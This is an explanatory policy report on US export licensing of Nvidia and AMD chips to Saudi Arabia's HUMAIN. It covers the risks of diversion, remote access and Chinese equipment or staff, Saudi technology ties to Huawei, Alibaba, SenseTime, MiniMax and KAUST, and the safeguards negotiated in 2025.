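# Saudi Arabia's Chinese technology ties and the US conditions on HUMAIN's chip purchases

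## The HUMAIN chip deals and why they needed US permission

HUMAIN is a Saudi artificial intelligence company that builds data centers, sells computing power and develops Arabic-language AI models. The kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund (PIF), owns the company, and Tareq Amin is its chief executive. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman announced its creation on May 12, 2025 (Rogelberg, 2025, *Nvidia’s huge deal with AI startup Humain*), a day before US President Donald Trump opened a Gulf tour in Riyadh. By September 2026, the company was preparing for a possible stock-market listing, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026). Its plans depend on American chips, and the US government controls where the most advanced ones may go, largely to keep them from China. Some US officials objected to the sales because Saudi Arabia also does business with Huawei and Chinese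 cloud companies and works with Chinese researchers.

On May 13, NVIDIA (2025) announced that HUMAIN would build data centers with up to 500 megawatts of capacity (the industry measures a site by the electrical power it can draw). Over five years, HUMAIN would fill them with several hundred thousand graphics processing units, or GPUs, the processors that do most AI work. The first phase would be a supercomputer with 18,000 GB300s from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The same day, Nvidia's rival AMD (2025) announced that it and HUMAIN would invest up to $10 billion to deploy another 500 megawatts over five years, in computing centers from Saudi Arabia to the United States.

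These were commercial announcements, and neither company claimed to hold an export license. AMD's cautionary statement told investors that export regulations and licensing requirements could disrupt the plan. Nvidia's equivalent statement mentioned neither by name. Some press coverage still treated the matter as settled. Rogelberg, for example, wrote that HUMAIN "will receive" the 18,000 chips. But unnamed people familiar with the talks told Gulf News, in *US to boost Saudi AI chip access even as China issues linger*, that the two governments had an early-stage accord and were still arguing over how to keep China away from the hardware. The Commerce Department authorized exports to HUMAIN in November 2025, six months after the announcements, according to Hancock (2026) in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*.

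### The license requirement

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes export rules and grants export licenses, first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later, its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the license requirement to many other countries, effective November 17, 2023. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, Saudi Arabia was among those countries, and BIS extended the requirement to keep Chinese firms from obtaining controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and branches.

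A company selling chips to HUMAIN first checks whether the product exceeds the performance limits in the rule, which the GB300 does by a wide margin. The seller then checks where the chips are going and where the buyer, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters. Because Saudi Arabia is a listed destination, the seller must apply to BIS before shipping the chips, and BIS reviews the application case by case.

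BIS applies a presumption of denial to sales to China, Macau and everywhere else in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries. For other listed destinations it applies a presumption of approval, unless the buyer or its parent is headquartered in one of the embargoed places. A Saudi state company buying chips for use in Riyadh therefore starts from a fairly good position on paper, while a Chinese company's Riyadh subsidiary does not.

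The presumption still leaves the decision with BIS. Besides approving an application outright, BIS can leave it pending, respond with an "intent to deny", return it without action or issue a license with restrictive conditions. One commenter on the earlier rules asked that any licensing data BIS might be required to release cover all four outcomes. Conditions matter most for HUMAIN, because they let BIS approve a sale while dictating who may use the chips and how. The license requirement also covers later transfers, whether within Saudi Arabia or out of it, so a license to supply one company does not allow that company to transfer the chips to another.

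Gulf News reports that Biden administration officials spent much of 2024, before HUMAIN existed, debating what conditions to attach to chip shipments to the Gulf. They wanted to protect the technology from China without setting terms so onerous that buyers turned away from American hardware. Saudi officials began negotiating a bilateral accord with them but stopped after Trump won the election.

### What the end of the diffusion rule changed

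In January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden's term ended, BIS added a second, much larger set of controls called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually known as the diffusion rule. It extended licensing to the whole world and, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies such as Japan and the United Kingdom were exempt from restrictions, while China, Russia and Iran faced the tightest ones. Saudi Arabia was in the middle tier with some 150 other countries, which infuriated Gulf governments that considered themselves American partners.

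Countries in the middle tier faced limits on computing power. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calculate that a foreign company meeting strict security standards could have bought computing power equal to 320,000 H100s by 2027. The H100 is an older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power. Trusted US companies could each have installed up to 7 percent of their computing base in any one middle-tier country.

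On May 13, 2025, the day of HUMAIN's announcements, BIS said it would not enforce the diffusion rule and would replace it. This removed the ceilings and tiers, but exporters still needed a license under the 2023 requirement to ship the chips to Saudi Arabia.

The withdrawal of the old ceiling probably made very little difference to HUMAIN's first purchase and mostly gave the company room to grow later. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that a GB200, the GB300's immediate predecessor, is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. At that rate, the first 18,000 units equal about 45,000 H100s, far below the ceiling. The five-year plan could exceed it, since even 200,000 units would equal 500,000 H100s. The comparison is inexact because the ceiling ran to 2027 and HUMAIN's plan runs to 2030.

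The rule's legal status remained unclear for eighteen months. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2025) wrote that BIS had formally rescinded it. Pillsbury, another law firm, described only a press release announcing a planned rescission, and noted that Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked Congress's chief auditor in November 2025 to decide the release's legal status. BIS sent a replacement rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

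Because companies were unsure which requirements had survived, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued written guidance. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31, confirmed that sellers still needed a license to supply any company with a Chinese headquarters or parent, wherever the chips were going. BIS finally removed most of the diffusion rule on November 19, 2026, and restored the pre-2025 country requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This uncertainty changed little in practice for sales to HUMAIN, because the Commerce Department had kept treating them as needing authorization, as the November 2025 approvals show.

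### Three routes to China

An export license governs the shipment of chips, but the worry about China is what happens after they arrive in Saudi Arabia. Gulf News reports that US officials had two risks in mind, diversion and remote access. The safeguards that Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy recommend imply a third risk, exposure through Chinese equipment or staff inside the data center.

**Diversion** is the physical transfer of a licensed chip to a buyer or country that the license does not allow. The obvious remedy is to count the chips. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy want regular reports to the US government on where the chips are, a requirement to get US authorization before transferring them, and cooperation with American investigators. Inspectors can then check the installed racks against the license. This works best for a few large sites with a known owner, which is what HUMAIN proposed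 to build. It works less well for chips that disappear before they are installed. Inspectors also can't tell who is using the installed chips by counting them, however accurate the count.

The second route is **remote access**, which means using a chip's computing power over a network, as any cloud customer does, without possessing the chip. A Chinese company could rent time on GB300s in Riyadh and train a model there while every rack stayed at its licensed location. The safeguard is customer screening, in which the operator finds out who its customers are and who owns them, and refuses or limits some of them.

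Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy would bar Chinese customers from using the chips to train advanced models or do military or intelligence work, but would allow some other uses. They argue that the United States benefits somewhat when Chinese firms depend on foreign cloud services, and that a total ban would help split the internet. They concede that even American cloud companies can see only some of what their customers do with the chips. Limits based on use are therefore hard to enforce. Screening customers by ownership is easier, though a Chinese user can hide behind a reseller or a company registered elsewhere.

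For most of this period, any requirement to screen HUMAIN's customers in this way had to come from the terms of a license, but a rule of November 2026 added a general one. According to Morrison Foerster, a seller now needs a license if it knows that the chips will go into a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies with a headquarters or parent in China or another embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to compare chips, summed across a data center or several linked ones. A separate BIS rule on sales to China puts chips such as Nvidia's H200 below 21,000 units each, so it would take somewhat more than 570 chips of that class to reach the threshold. HUMAIN's first 18,000 GB300s are more powerful, so a small fraction of them would be enough. The rule also covers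 an operator that takes on Chinese customers after delivery, but it does not cover rentals below the threshold.

**Chinese equipment or staff** inside the data center could expose the technology even if no chips are moved and there are no Chinese customers. Someone could steal model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model) or technical know-how through a supplier's maintenance channel or an engineer with access to the machines. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy would require companies receiving large quantities of chips to cut financial and ownership links to China and remove Chinese technology, including networking gear from Huawei and ZTE. They would also require large sites to follow the National Security Agency's guidance on running AI systems securely. Rules on who may enter the building or administer the servers address the risk from staff.

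Safeguards of this kind cover only the data center itself. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy treat Huawei's role in Gulf 5G networks as a separate issue on which Washington might seek an additional concession, so a site with no Chinese equipment could still connect to a national network that contains a lot of it. BIS guidance from May 2025 bars anyone from using Huawei's Ascend AI chips, according to Crowell & Moring's summary, but Huawei also sells other products. Personnel rules are limited too, because vetting checks an employee's background and cannot guarantee later conduct.

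### How large is the risk?

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, argued in Riyadh on May 13, 2025 that Washington had been too anxious. The Reuters report by Maccioni, Saba and colleagues quotes him as saying that "(Diffusion) is not a risk with a friend like Saudi Arabia". The reporters put the first word in brackets, and Economy Middle East's *U.S. seeks stronger tech ties with Saudi Arabia, Middle East partners* also prints "Diffusion". Diffusion here means the spread of American technology to other countries, which Sacks favors. He made a weaker claim about diversion in the same sentence, saying that people had greatly misunderstood it. A week earlier he had written on X that the United States must take aggressive steps to stop chips from reaching China illegally, as long as this did not block sales to partners who accept reasonable security conditions.

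Sacks gave his main reason a month later at an Amazon conference. *Trump's AI czar downplays risk AI chip exports could be smuggled* (Alper, 2025) reports him saying that the chips sit in server racks eight feet tall that weigh two tons, although people talk as if they could leave in a briefcase, and that it is easy to check the racks are still there. In July, he said he knew the Gulf states would honor their security agreements, and asked whether Washington had to alienate everybody in the region (The National, 2025). The chip industry made the commercial argument that countries that cannot buy American chips will buy Chinese ones.

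In March 2026, the US Justice Department indicted Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and two others over an alleged scheme that, in the department's words, sent "massive quantities of servers" to China (quoted in The National, 2026). The allegations concern smuggling in general, not HUMAIN. If they are true, they weaken the argument that servers are too big and heavy to smuggle easily. Sacks still has a point about racks already installed at a site that inspectors can visit.

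His argument doesn't address remote access, which lets people use the chips without moving them. The Trump administration later acted on this problem. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security explained the November rule by saying that American computing power was becoming easier to reach through data centers in third countries.

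ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, disputed the commercial argument. It said that China is acutely short of AI chips and cannot make more, so every chip China sent to Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates would leave one fewer at home. That counters the fear of immediately losing the Gulf market to China, but it is less convincing over the five years of HUMAIN's plan, when Chinese output could grow.

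Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, the most detailed of the named skeptics, did not object to the first sale. They judged tens of thousands of chips over two or three years a manageable risk, and HUMAIN's 18,000 too few to threaten the American lead. They wrote that this many chips could still be used to model nuclear weapons or analyze intelligence, but that a limit low enough to prevent this would be impractical because so many users can already rent clusters of that size remotely. They were concerned about sales of around 400,000 H100-equivalents or more within two years, enough to put a Saudi or Emirati company on course for data centers at the frontier of AI development. Patel, Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025) viewed the Gulf agreements more favorably in *AI Arrives In The Middle East*. They thought the agreements strengthened the American position, and that Washington could address all of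 the real concerns they raised.

The sharper disagreement is over trust. Sacks relied on friendship and signed agreements, while Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wanted no deal unless the host country would reliably give Washington the information it needs to catch a violation and leave it the means to respond. Because AI chips need replacing every three to five years, the two regard the threat to refuse the next license as the US government's strongest tool, though it works only as long as the buyer still needs American chips.

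## Saudi links to Huawei, Chinese cloud companies and Chinese researchers

Saudi Arabia was buying Chinese technology well before HUMAIN existed, and at least one of the state companies now part of HUMAIN had Chinese partners. Some of these links have more to do with American chips than others. A mobile network that runs on Huawei equipment doesn't give anyone in China access to a GB300, but a Chinese company that builds AI models for HUMAIN would at least have a reason to use one.

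### Huawei's networks and cloud region

Much of Saudi Arabia's telecommunications network relies on Huawei and other Chinese suppliers, according to *Unpacking the China File in U.S.-Saudi Relations*, a Washington Institute for Near East Policy analysis (Rumley, 2025). Rumley's source for this is a 2020 article, which is better evidence of long-standing dependence than of Huawei's current share. He still treated the dependence as current in November 2025, when he urged the Trump administration to seek Huawei's removal from Saudi networks as part of any defense pact. Britain and Japan had removed Huawei from their 5G networks under US pressure during Trump's first term.

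Telecom equipment is relevant to only one of the three routes to China, the one through Chinese equipment or staff, and only indirectly. A Huawei switch in a phone company's network does not give anyone a way to move chips or rent out their computing power. It might let someone monitor or interrupt the traffic between a data center and its customers, though encryption would limit what they could read.

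Huawei Cloud launched a Riyadh "region" (a group of data centers sold as one location) on September 4, 2023, and said it would serve the Middle East, Central Asia and Africa from there (Huawei Cloud, 2023). Mobile World Live's *Huawei opens cloud facility in Saudi Arabia* says the launch built on a memorandum that Huawei and the Saudi government signed in late 2022. TechNode's *Chinese tech giant Huawei opens a cloud data center in Saudi Arabia* (2023) reports that Huawei had also announced in February 2023 that it would invest $400 million in the region over five years, and had set up its regional headquarters in Riyadh. The headquarters mattered because the Saudi government had said it would stop signing contracts with foreign companies without one after 2023.

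Huawei planned to support Saudi government services, run Arabic language models and offer its Pangu 3.0 model to ministries, banks and manufacturers. It promised to train 200,000 developers in the kingdom within five years. Steven Yi, Huawei's regional president, called the cloud "a bridge that will bring other Chinese companies to Saudi Arabia", according to Inside Telecom's *China's Huawei opens cloud data centre in Saudi Arabia in regional push*. At LEAP 2025, a technology conference in Riyadh, Huawei Cloud (2025) promoted its Saudi cloud region as a hub for AI development. The cloud region probably still operates in 2026, because the investment plan runs to early 2028, but a company statement from 2025 is not proof.

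As a Chinese company, Huawei would face a presumption of denial if it sought GB300s for this region. Chinese customers who rent from Huawei in Riyadh are therefore not using HUMAIN's chips. The region could make diversion easier, because Huawei is a large Chinese operator with data centers in the same country as HUMAIN's, and an illicit transfer is easier to arrange with a nearby buyer. That is an inference from geography, and Rumley doesn't accuse Huawei of attempting diversion.

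### Alibaba and other cloud providers

Alibaba entered the Saudi market through a joint venture with Saudi shareholders. On December 28, 2020, the telecom operator stc and the venture capital fund eWTP Arabia Capital said they would offer public cloud services with Alibaba's cloud arm, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Saudi Arabia all set to be the epicenter of operations* (2020). The Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence (SCAI), which PIF wholly owned, and the Saudi Information Technology Company also joined the venture. It started with 894 million riyals ($238 million) in capital, Verdict reports. Alibaba had promised to invest up to $500 million in the kingdom over five years, according to Qu's *Alibaba’s cloud services business launches two new data centres* in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns.

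The venture, Saudi Cloud Computing Company, opened two data centers in Riyadh in June 2022 and made the city Alibaba Cloud's Middle East hub, according to Arab News' *Saudi Cloud Computing Co. launches services* (2022). In November 2025, Rumley listed the data centers and an Alibaba training academy among the kingdom's ties to China.

A joint venture of this kind is hard to handle under a licensing system based on where companies have their headquarters. If Alibaba is only one of several shareholders, a Riyadh-based venture might avoid the presumption of denial that a wholly Chinese company would face. BIS would then have to judge Alibaba's role itself. The main risk is remote access, since a cloud company rents out computing power and Alibaba brings Chinese customers and engineers who could use it.

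Rumley writes that two other Chinese companies, China Mobile International and Shanghai Lummington, have begun building very large data centers in Riyadh and Jeddah. According to the trade report he links to, the project is called Desert Dragon, and ICS Arabia is the company breaking ground. The report gives a capacity of 187 megawatts, more than a third of the 500 megawatts in HUMAIN's plan with Nvidia. The sites' operator will need many processors, and if it cannot get American ones under license, it will have to buy Chinese chips or find American ones some other way. The project therefore deserves more attention as a diversion risk than Huawei's phone networks do, although Rumley reports only that construction has begun.

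### The Chinese partnerships that came with SCAI

SCAI also invested Saudi state money in a joint venture with SenseTime, a Hong Kong-based AI company known for facial recognition. SCAI (2022) announced on September 13, 2022 that it was putting in 776 million riyals, about $207 million, and that the venture would build an AI laboratory in the kingdom. Biometric Update's *SenseTime wins deals in Saudi Arabia in return for investment* summarizes a Financial Times report that Chinese technology companies were also investing in Saudi Arabia, forming local ventures to qualify for Saudi contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars. SenseTime won one such contract from Neom, the planned megacity in the northwest.

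HUMAIN then absorbed SCAI. On October 28, 2025, PIF (2025) said that it had recently transferred SCAI to HUMAIN, and a notice on SCAI's website describes the company as now part of HUMAIN (SCAI, 2025). Neither statement lists the shareholdings that moved. An acquired company normally keeps its investments, so HUMAIN probably now holds SCAI's shares in the Alibaba and SenseTime ventures, although PIF could have taken them out before the transfer. In November 2025, SenseTime still described its venture with SCAI, SenseTime MEA, as a joint venture with PIF, which fits either possibility because PIF owns HUMAIN.

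The transfer complicates HUMAIN's assurances to Washington. In the same week, Tareq Amin said that HUMAIN would never buy Huawei equipment, according to Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025). That promise covers only purchases from Huawei and would not stop HUMAIN from co-owning a business with another Chinese company.

The SenseTime venture remains active. It signed an agreement with Riyadh's King Saud University on November 11, 2025 to open an AI center, and it is building a GPU cluster to serve the center and outside clients, including energy companies and smart-city projects, according to Middle East AI News' *King Saud University, SenseTime MEA launch AI innovation centre*. SenseTime did not name the chips' manufacturer. Taibo's *SenseTime will establish an Artificial Intelligence Joint Innovation Center in Saudi Arabia* (2025) describes them as Chinese-made,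 but it is a brief item on a little-known site and deserves little weight.

If it is right, the cluster gives China no American computing power. It would still be a problem for Washington, because Saudi institutions that can get usable Chinese chips have less to lose when the United States refuses a license. American chips in the same cluster would be a much more direct concern, because a company with a Chinese partner would run them and choose the customers.

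HUMAIN may inherit more Chinese ties from the businesses and assets it absorbs. It grew out of the purchase and merger of existing Saudi AI businesses, according to Semafor's *PIF’s AI unit has already sold out its data center capacity*. PIF's October announcement described a non-binding term sheet under which the state oil company, Saudi Aramco, would take a significant minority stake in HUMAIN and contribute its own AI assets. If the deal closes, those assets could include Aramco's work with the Chinese AI company DeepSeek.

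### DeepSeek and MiniMax

Rumley writes that Aramco uses DeepSeek in its data centers. Techreport's *Saudi Arabia’s AI Ambitions Sandwiched Between US and China* instead says that Aramco "offered its data centers to DeepSeek" in February 2025. It adds that Amin Nasser, Aramco's chief executive, credited DeepSeek with lowering costs and raising efficiency.

The two descriptions differ in whether DeepSeek gets access to Aramco's computers. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so Aramco can download one and run it on its own machines without giving DeepSeek access. If Aramco let DeepSeek use the machines, a leading Chinese AI developer would gain remote access to computing power in Saudi Arabia. Nasser's remark about savings fits the first case, in which Aramco only uses the software. Techreport treats the offer as a reason to doubt assurances from HUMAIN and the data center developer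 DataVolt that Chinese companies will not use their sites. That inference is weak, since Aramco is a separate company and may not have given DeepSeek any machine time. However, Amin ran Aramco's technology arm before he led HUMAIN, so he has shaped both companies' AI strategies.

HUMAIN's own clearest Chinese link is humain-m3, an Arabic language model that it commissioned from the Chinese AI company MiniMax and presented on September 3, 2026 (HUMAIN, 2026). MiniMax took the design of its M3 model and trained it further on more than one trillion tokens (word fragments) of Arabic text. humain-m3 has 428 billion parameters (the numbers set in training). According to the announcement, as GDN Online carried it, the model had the highest average score of the leading models that HUMAIN tested on seven public Arabic benchmarks. HUMAIN offers it through its platform, HUMAIN Node, and planned to publish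 the weights in October under MiniMax's license.

Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China's MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) presents the deal as a sign that the kingdom is deepening its AI ties with China while it pursues American partnerships. In an interview with Martin (2026), *The 'Switzerland' of AI*, Amin said he wanted HUMAIN to be a marketplace for open models that stays neutral in the US-China rivalry, and pointed to partnerships with the American company Reflection AI and France's Mistral. He also said HUMAIN relied on other companies' models because it was short of computing power and experienced researchers. It had trained its own Arabic model, ALLAM, on about 4,000 GPUs, while OpenAI had hundreds of thousands. He said open models would keep the company supplied whatever happened politically.

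Running a Chinese model on American chips in Riyadh does not transfer those chips to China. MiniMax's role in training the model is harder to assess, because HUMAIN did not say where the training took place or on whose hardware. If MiniMax used its own machines, HUMAIN bought a service from China and no controlled technology moved. If it used HUMAIN's, a Chinese company trained an advanced model on chips that the United States licensed for Saudi use. Nothing in the announcement suggests that MiniMax used HUMAIN's machines, but a regulator would want to know, and HUMAIN could easily say.

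### AceGPT and Chinese researchers at KAUST

The same concern had come up three years earlier at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), the kingdom's leading research university. Jinchao Xu, an American-Chinese mathematician there, built an Arabic-focused language model called AceGPT with the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, and the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data. The team started from Llama 2, which the American company Meta had already released openly, according to CoinGeek's *Saudi Arabia enters AI race with AceGPT launch*. The chatbot worked in Arabic, Chinese and English.

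In October 2023 the Financial Times reported that the project had caused alarm inside the university (Kerr, Al-Atrush and colleagues, 2023, *Saudi-China collaboration raises concerns about access to AI chips*). KAUST was waiting for Shaheen III, a supercomputer with Nvidia chips that would offer about 20 times the computing power of its existing Shaheen II. Unnamed people at KAUST said many of those involved had warned the leadership that Chinese relationships could put the delivery at risk. "They don’t want to upset the US government," one said. The worry was reasonable, since the US license requirement for Saudi Arabia took effect about five weeks later.

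KAUST replied that AceGPT was "an individual research project by one of our professors" and had not run on Shaheen II. It added that it complied with US export rules and strictly controlled access to its computers. If true, this answers the narrow charge that Chinese partners had used the university's main supercomputer, but KAUST did not identify the machines that Xu's team did use. Adapting Llama 2 takes far less computing power than training a model from scratch, so the team would not have needed a supercomputer like Shaheen II, and the Shenzhen partners could have supplied the hardware.

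KAUST's ties to China also extended beyond one professor's work on AceGPT. Its president at the time, Tony Chan, had signed agreements with Shenzhen universities to share research capabilities and exchange talent. By KAUST's figures, Chinese academics made up 20 percent of its students, 34 percent of its postdoctoral researchers and 9 percent of its faculty. A staff member told Kerr and colleagues that Chinese universities supplied cheaper interns and students for routine work, including testing GPUs. According to Rumley, the New York Times found in 2024 that dozens of students at KAUST came from Chinese universities with military links.

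These figures are more relevant to the staff route than AceGPT is. People who test and use advanced processors learn how to run them, and they take that knowledge with them when they leave. The German broadcaster DW cites the analyst Martin Chorzempa on the possibility that China could gain by sending people to work and learn in the Gulf, even if it never obtained the chips. But much of what they would learn is ordinary academic knowledge, and AceGPT was built on a model that anyone in Shenzhen could already download.

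Chan's successor, Edward Byrne, later signaled that KAUST would cut its Chinese ties if they endangered its supply of American chips, according to GZERO Media's *A Saudi tech institute chooses the US over China*. Rumley was still calling for the removal of Chinese personnel from KAUST in November 2025, which suggests he thought the university had not removed them.

### Dependence without a known diversion

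Rumley's survey includes no case of anyone diverting American AI chips from Saudi Arabia to China, though he had a strong reason to cite one because he was arguing that Washington should roll back Chinese influence in the kingdom. The people at KAUST who spoke to the Financial Times feared Washington's reaction to the Chinese partnerships, but Kerr and colleagues do not report that any of them alleged a leak. This lack of reported cases offers only limited reassurance about HUMAIN, because it had no licensed GB300s that could have been diverted before November 2025.

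These links are evidence that Saudi Arabia depends on China commercially. China took 15.2 percent of Saudi exports in January 2025 and supplied 26.4 percent of imports, according to Techreport, and Chinese companies sell the kingdom phone networks, cloud services and now AI models. A complete break would be expensive, which gives Saudi officials a reason to resist broad American demands even if they don't intend to pass on chips. Rumley also describes a worry that countries relying on Chinese technology may copy the ways Beijing uses it to govern. SenseTime's facial recognition and smart-city work is more relevant to that worry than to where Nvidia processors end up.

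In 2023, an agreement between the US defense company RTX and a Saudi firm to jointly produce radar and air defense systems collapsed because of the Saudi firm's links to Chinese and Russian defense companies, Rumley writes. Other Western companies reportedly backed away as well. Rumley says the American concern was protecting proprietary information, and mentions no evidence that any had leaked.

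## What Washington asked for and what the Saudi side promised

American officials told Saudi officials to choose between Chinese and American technology for the kingdom's planned semiconductor industry, according to Bloomberg reporting that TIME carried in May 2024, a year before HUMAIN existed. The demand was part of wider talks on national security. TIME does not name the American officials who made it.

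Amit Midha described a milder request on the record. He ran Alat, an investment company for chips and AI with $100 billion of PIF capital, and told Bloomberg that so far the Americans had asked Saudi Arabia to "keep manufacturing and supply chains completely separate". He added that "we will divest" if the Chinese partnerships became a problem for the United States, which left it to Washington to ask. Under the milder request, a company could keep a Chinese partner in one factory and an American partner in another, which it couldn't do if it had to choose between them. Both accounts could be accurate if US officials asked for different things in different meetings.

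Washington had already got more than that from the United Arab Emirates. G42, Abu Dhabi's leading AI company, agreed to divest from Chinese technology to keep its access to American systems, and Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in it. G42 also sold a stake in TikTok's owner, ByteDance, that it had bought in March 2023 for at least $100 million, according to Al-Monitor (2024). Unnamed people told Bloomberg, in a story that NDTV carried, that some US officials still doubted G42's commitment a year later.

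Saudi Arabia moved more cautiously. By September 2024 the government had limited its dealings with Chinese firms but was keeping China as an option in case the United States cut it off from the best chips, according to unnamed people with knowledge of Saudi policy cited in Semafor's *US closer to green lighting Nvidia chips for Saudi Arabia* (2024). Huawei and Alibaba still had stands at Riyadh's AI summit that month, though one regular participant noticed fewer Chinese visitors than before.

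That autumn, Edward Byrne signaled that KAUST would put American chips ahead of its Chinese ties. He had a reason to be accommodating at the time. According to GZERO Media, the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority had just announced a deal for 5,000 Nvidia chips that still needed US approval. Like Midha, Byrne spoke for one institution and made his offer conditional. Saudi officials dropped the bilateral talks after Trump's election, so 2024 ended with offers from individual institutions but no agreement between the governments.

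### The draft terms of May 2025

When Trump reached Riyadh in May 2025, his negotiators were discussing a much more intrusive condition. The US government would control access to data centers that used American chips, according to the unnamed people who spoke to Gulf News. These people did not say who would get access or on what terms. Washington could have vetted every company that rented the machines if "access" meant customers, but a rule about entry to the building would have addressed the risk from staff and done little about remote use.

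The two sides also discussed data embassies, which the law firm Reed Smith defines as data centers that stand in one country but come under the legal jurisdiction of another. Estonia and Luxembourg agreed on the first one in 2017. Saudi Arabia's finance minister, Mohammed Al-Jadaan, said in January 2025 that the kingdom was working on rules for them, and in April its technology regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law.

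The draft describes three kinds of hub, according to the advisory firm DGA Group (2025). In a private hub, a foreign government (the "guest country") runs the site alone. In an extended hub, an authorized company runs it under the guest country's laws and may serve other customers. A virtual hub has a local operator but comes under foreign jurisdiction.

An American cloud company in an extended hub could therefore operate in Riyadh under US law, which might make it easier for American authorities to demand its records. But the arrangement decides which country's law applies to the data, and keeping Chinese customers off the processors would require a separate rule. The draft invited foreign governments and companies in general and did not mention the US deal, so in principle China could have asked for a hub too. Saudi Arabia has not enacted the law, according to the law firm CMS's guide *AI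 laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*.

Saudi negotiators suggested that they might install American chips in facilities that contained Huawei hardware, though not Huawei's AI chips, according to the Bloomberg story in NDTV, which relied on nearly a dozen unnamed people. The US delegation rejected the idea in the meeting. David Sacks then suggested that the team should at least evaluate it. Some colleagues thought he was proposing to examine the security problem on technical grounds, while others thought he was dismissing the concern altogether. The accord did not include the idea.

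The terms did include "high-level language" barring Chinese firms from accessing the chips, according to the same people. Some senior officials thought this was too vague and wanted legally binding provisions before anyone announced a deal. So by mid-May the two governments had apparently agreed on the principle but not on how to enforce it.

### The warning about Huawei's Ascend chips

On May 13, the Commerce Department publicly warned companies against using Huawei's Ascend processors, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's AI chips. It initially said that using them "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. Violators could face criminal penalties, according to Semafor's *US hardens stance on Huawei AI chips* (2025).

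The department soon softened the announcement. The revised version, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), refers instead to guidance "alerting industry to the risks" of using advanced Chinese chips, including specific Ascend models. The Japan Times reported the following week that China had accused the Trump administration of undermining recent trade talks in Geneva with the original warning. That public complaint probably didn't cause the change, because Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) dates an updated press release to May 16, though Beijing could have objected privately before then.

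The guidance itself remained strict. BIS wrote that the chips "were likely developed or produced in violation of U.S. export controls", according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. In practice, this prohibits both Americans and foreigners from using, selling, financing or servicing the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*. The same prohibition covers comparable chips from other Chinese companies.

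This went further than anything HUMAIN could promise, because it also applied to Aramco, telecom operators and Saudi ministries. It did not cover Huawei's ordinary network equipment.

### HUMAIN's guarantees and the November partnership

By late October 2025, the Trump administration had still not publicly approved the Nvidia exports, according to Semafor's *Saudi Arabia’s HUMAIN sharpens AI playbook* (2025). Tareq Amin said he was confident it would, because HUMAIN had given American officials detailed guarantees, including that it would not buy Huawei equipment. "In our case, I will never do that," he told Bloomberg. This is HUMAIN's clearest on-record promise, but Amin did not say whether Washington had accepted the company's guarantees as sufficient.

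Amin had once been a vice president at Huawei's carrier business, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Tareq Amin*, so he presumably knew what he was giving up. It probably wasn't much, because HUMAIN already had supply agreements with Nvidia and AMD, and that same week Qualcomm, another American chip company, said HUMAIN would install 200 megawatts of Qualcomm's AI processors. With three American suppliers, HUMAIN can do without Huawei's AI chips as long as Washington lets those suppliers deliver.

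Al Majalla's *Buying a brain* reports a broader condition, that the United States "explicitly prohibited Chinese equipment in the data centres". The Saudi-owned magazine published the article the month after the crown prince's November visit to Washington. The article also reports that Saudi Arabia was willing to implement safeguards but "rejected any arrangements that compromised its technological sovereignty". It gives no source for these claims and doesn't list the arrangements that Riyadh refused. A likely one is the May proposal for American control of access.

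Al Majalla also reports that the talks covered where to store the chips, who could use them and which network they would join. Washington would get some ability to monitor the chips, and Saudi Arabia would confine them to approved uses. Riyadh may have accepted oversight but refused direct control, though this is hard to reconcile with the article's description of American companies managing the Gulf data centers under American regulatory standards. The magazine puts the purchase at nearly 18,000 chips, which is the size of HUMAIN's first order in May, not the larger number the Commerce Department approved in November. Its account of the equipment ban is plausible because US negotiators had already refused to allow Huawei hardware in the same facilities, but it needs confirmation.

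The official text is much less specific. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes an AI memorandum of understanding that gives the kingdom access to American systems "while protecting U.S. technology from foreign influence". The fact sheet does not mention China, Huawei or any means of enforcement. It says civil nuclear cooperation must meet "strong nonproliferation standards" but cites no equivalent standard for AI.

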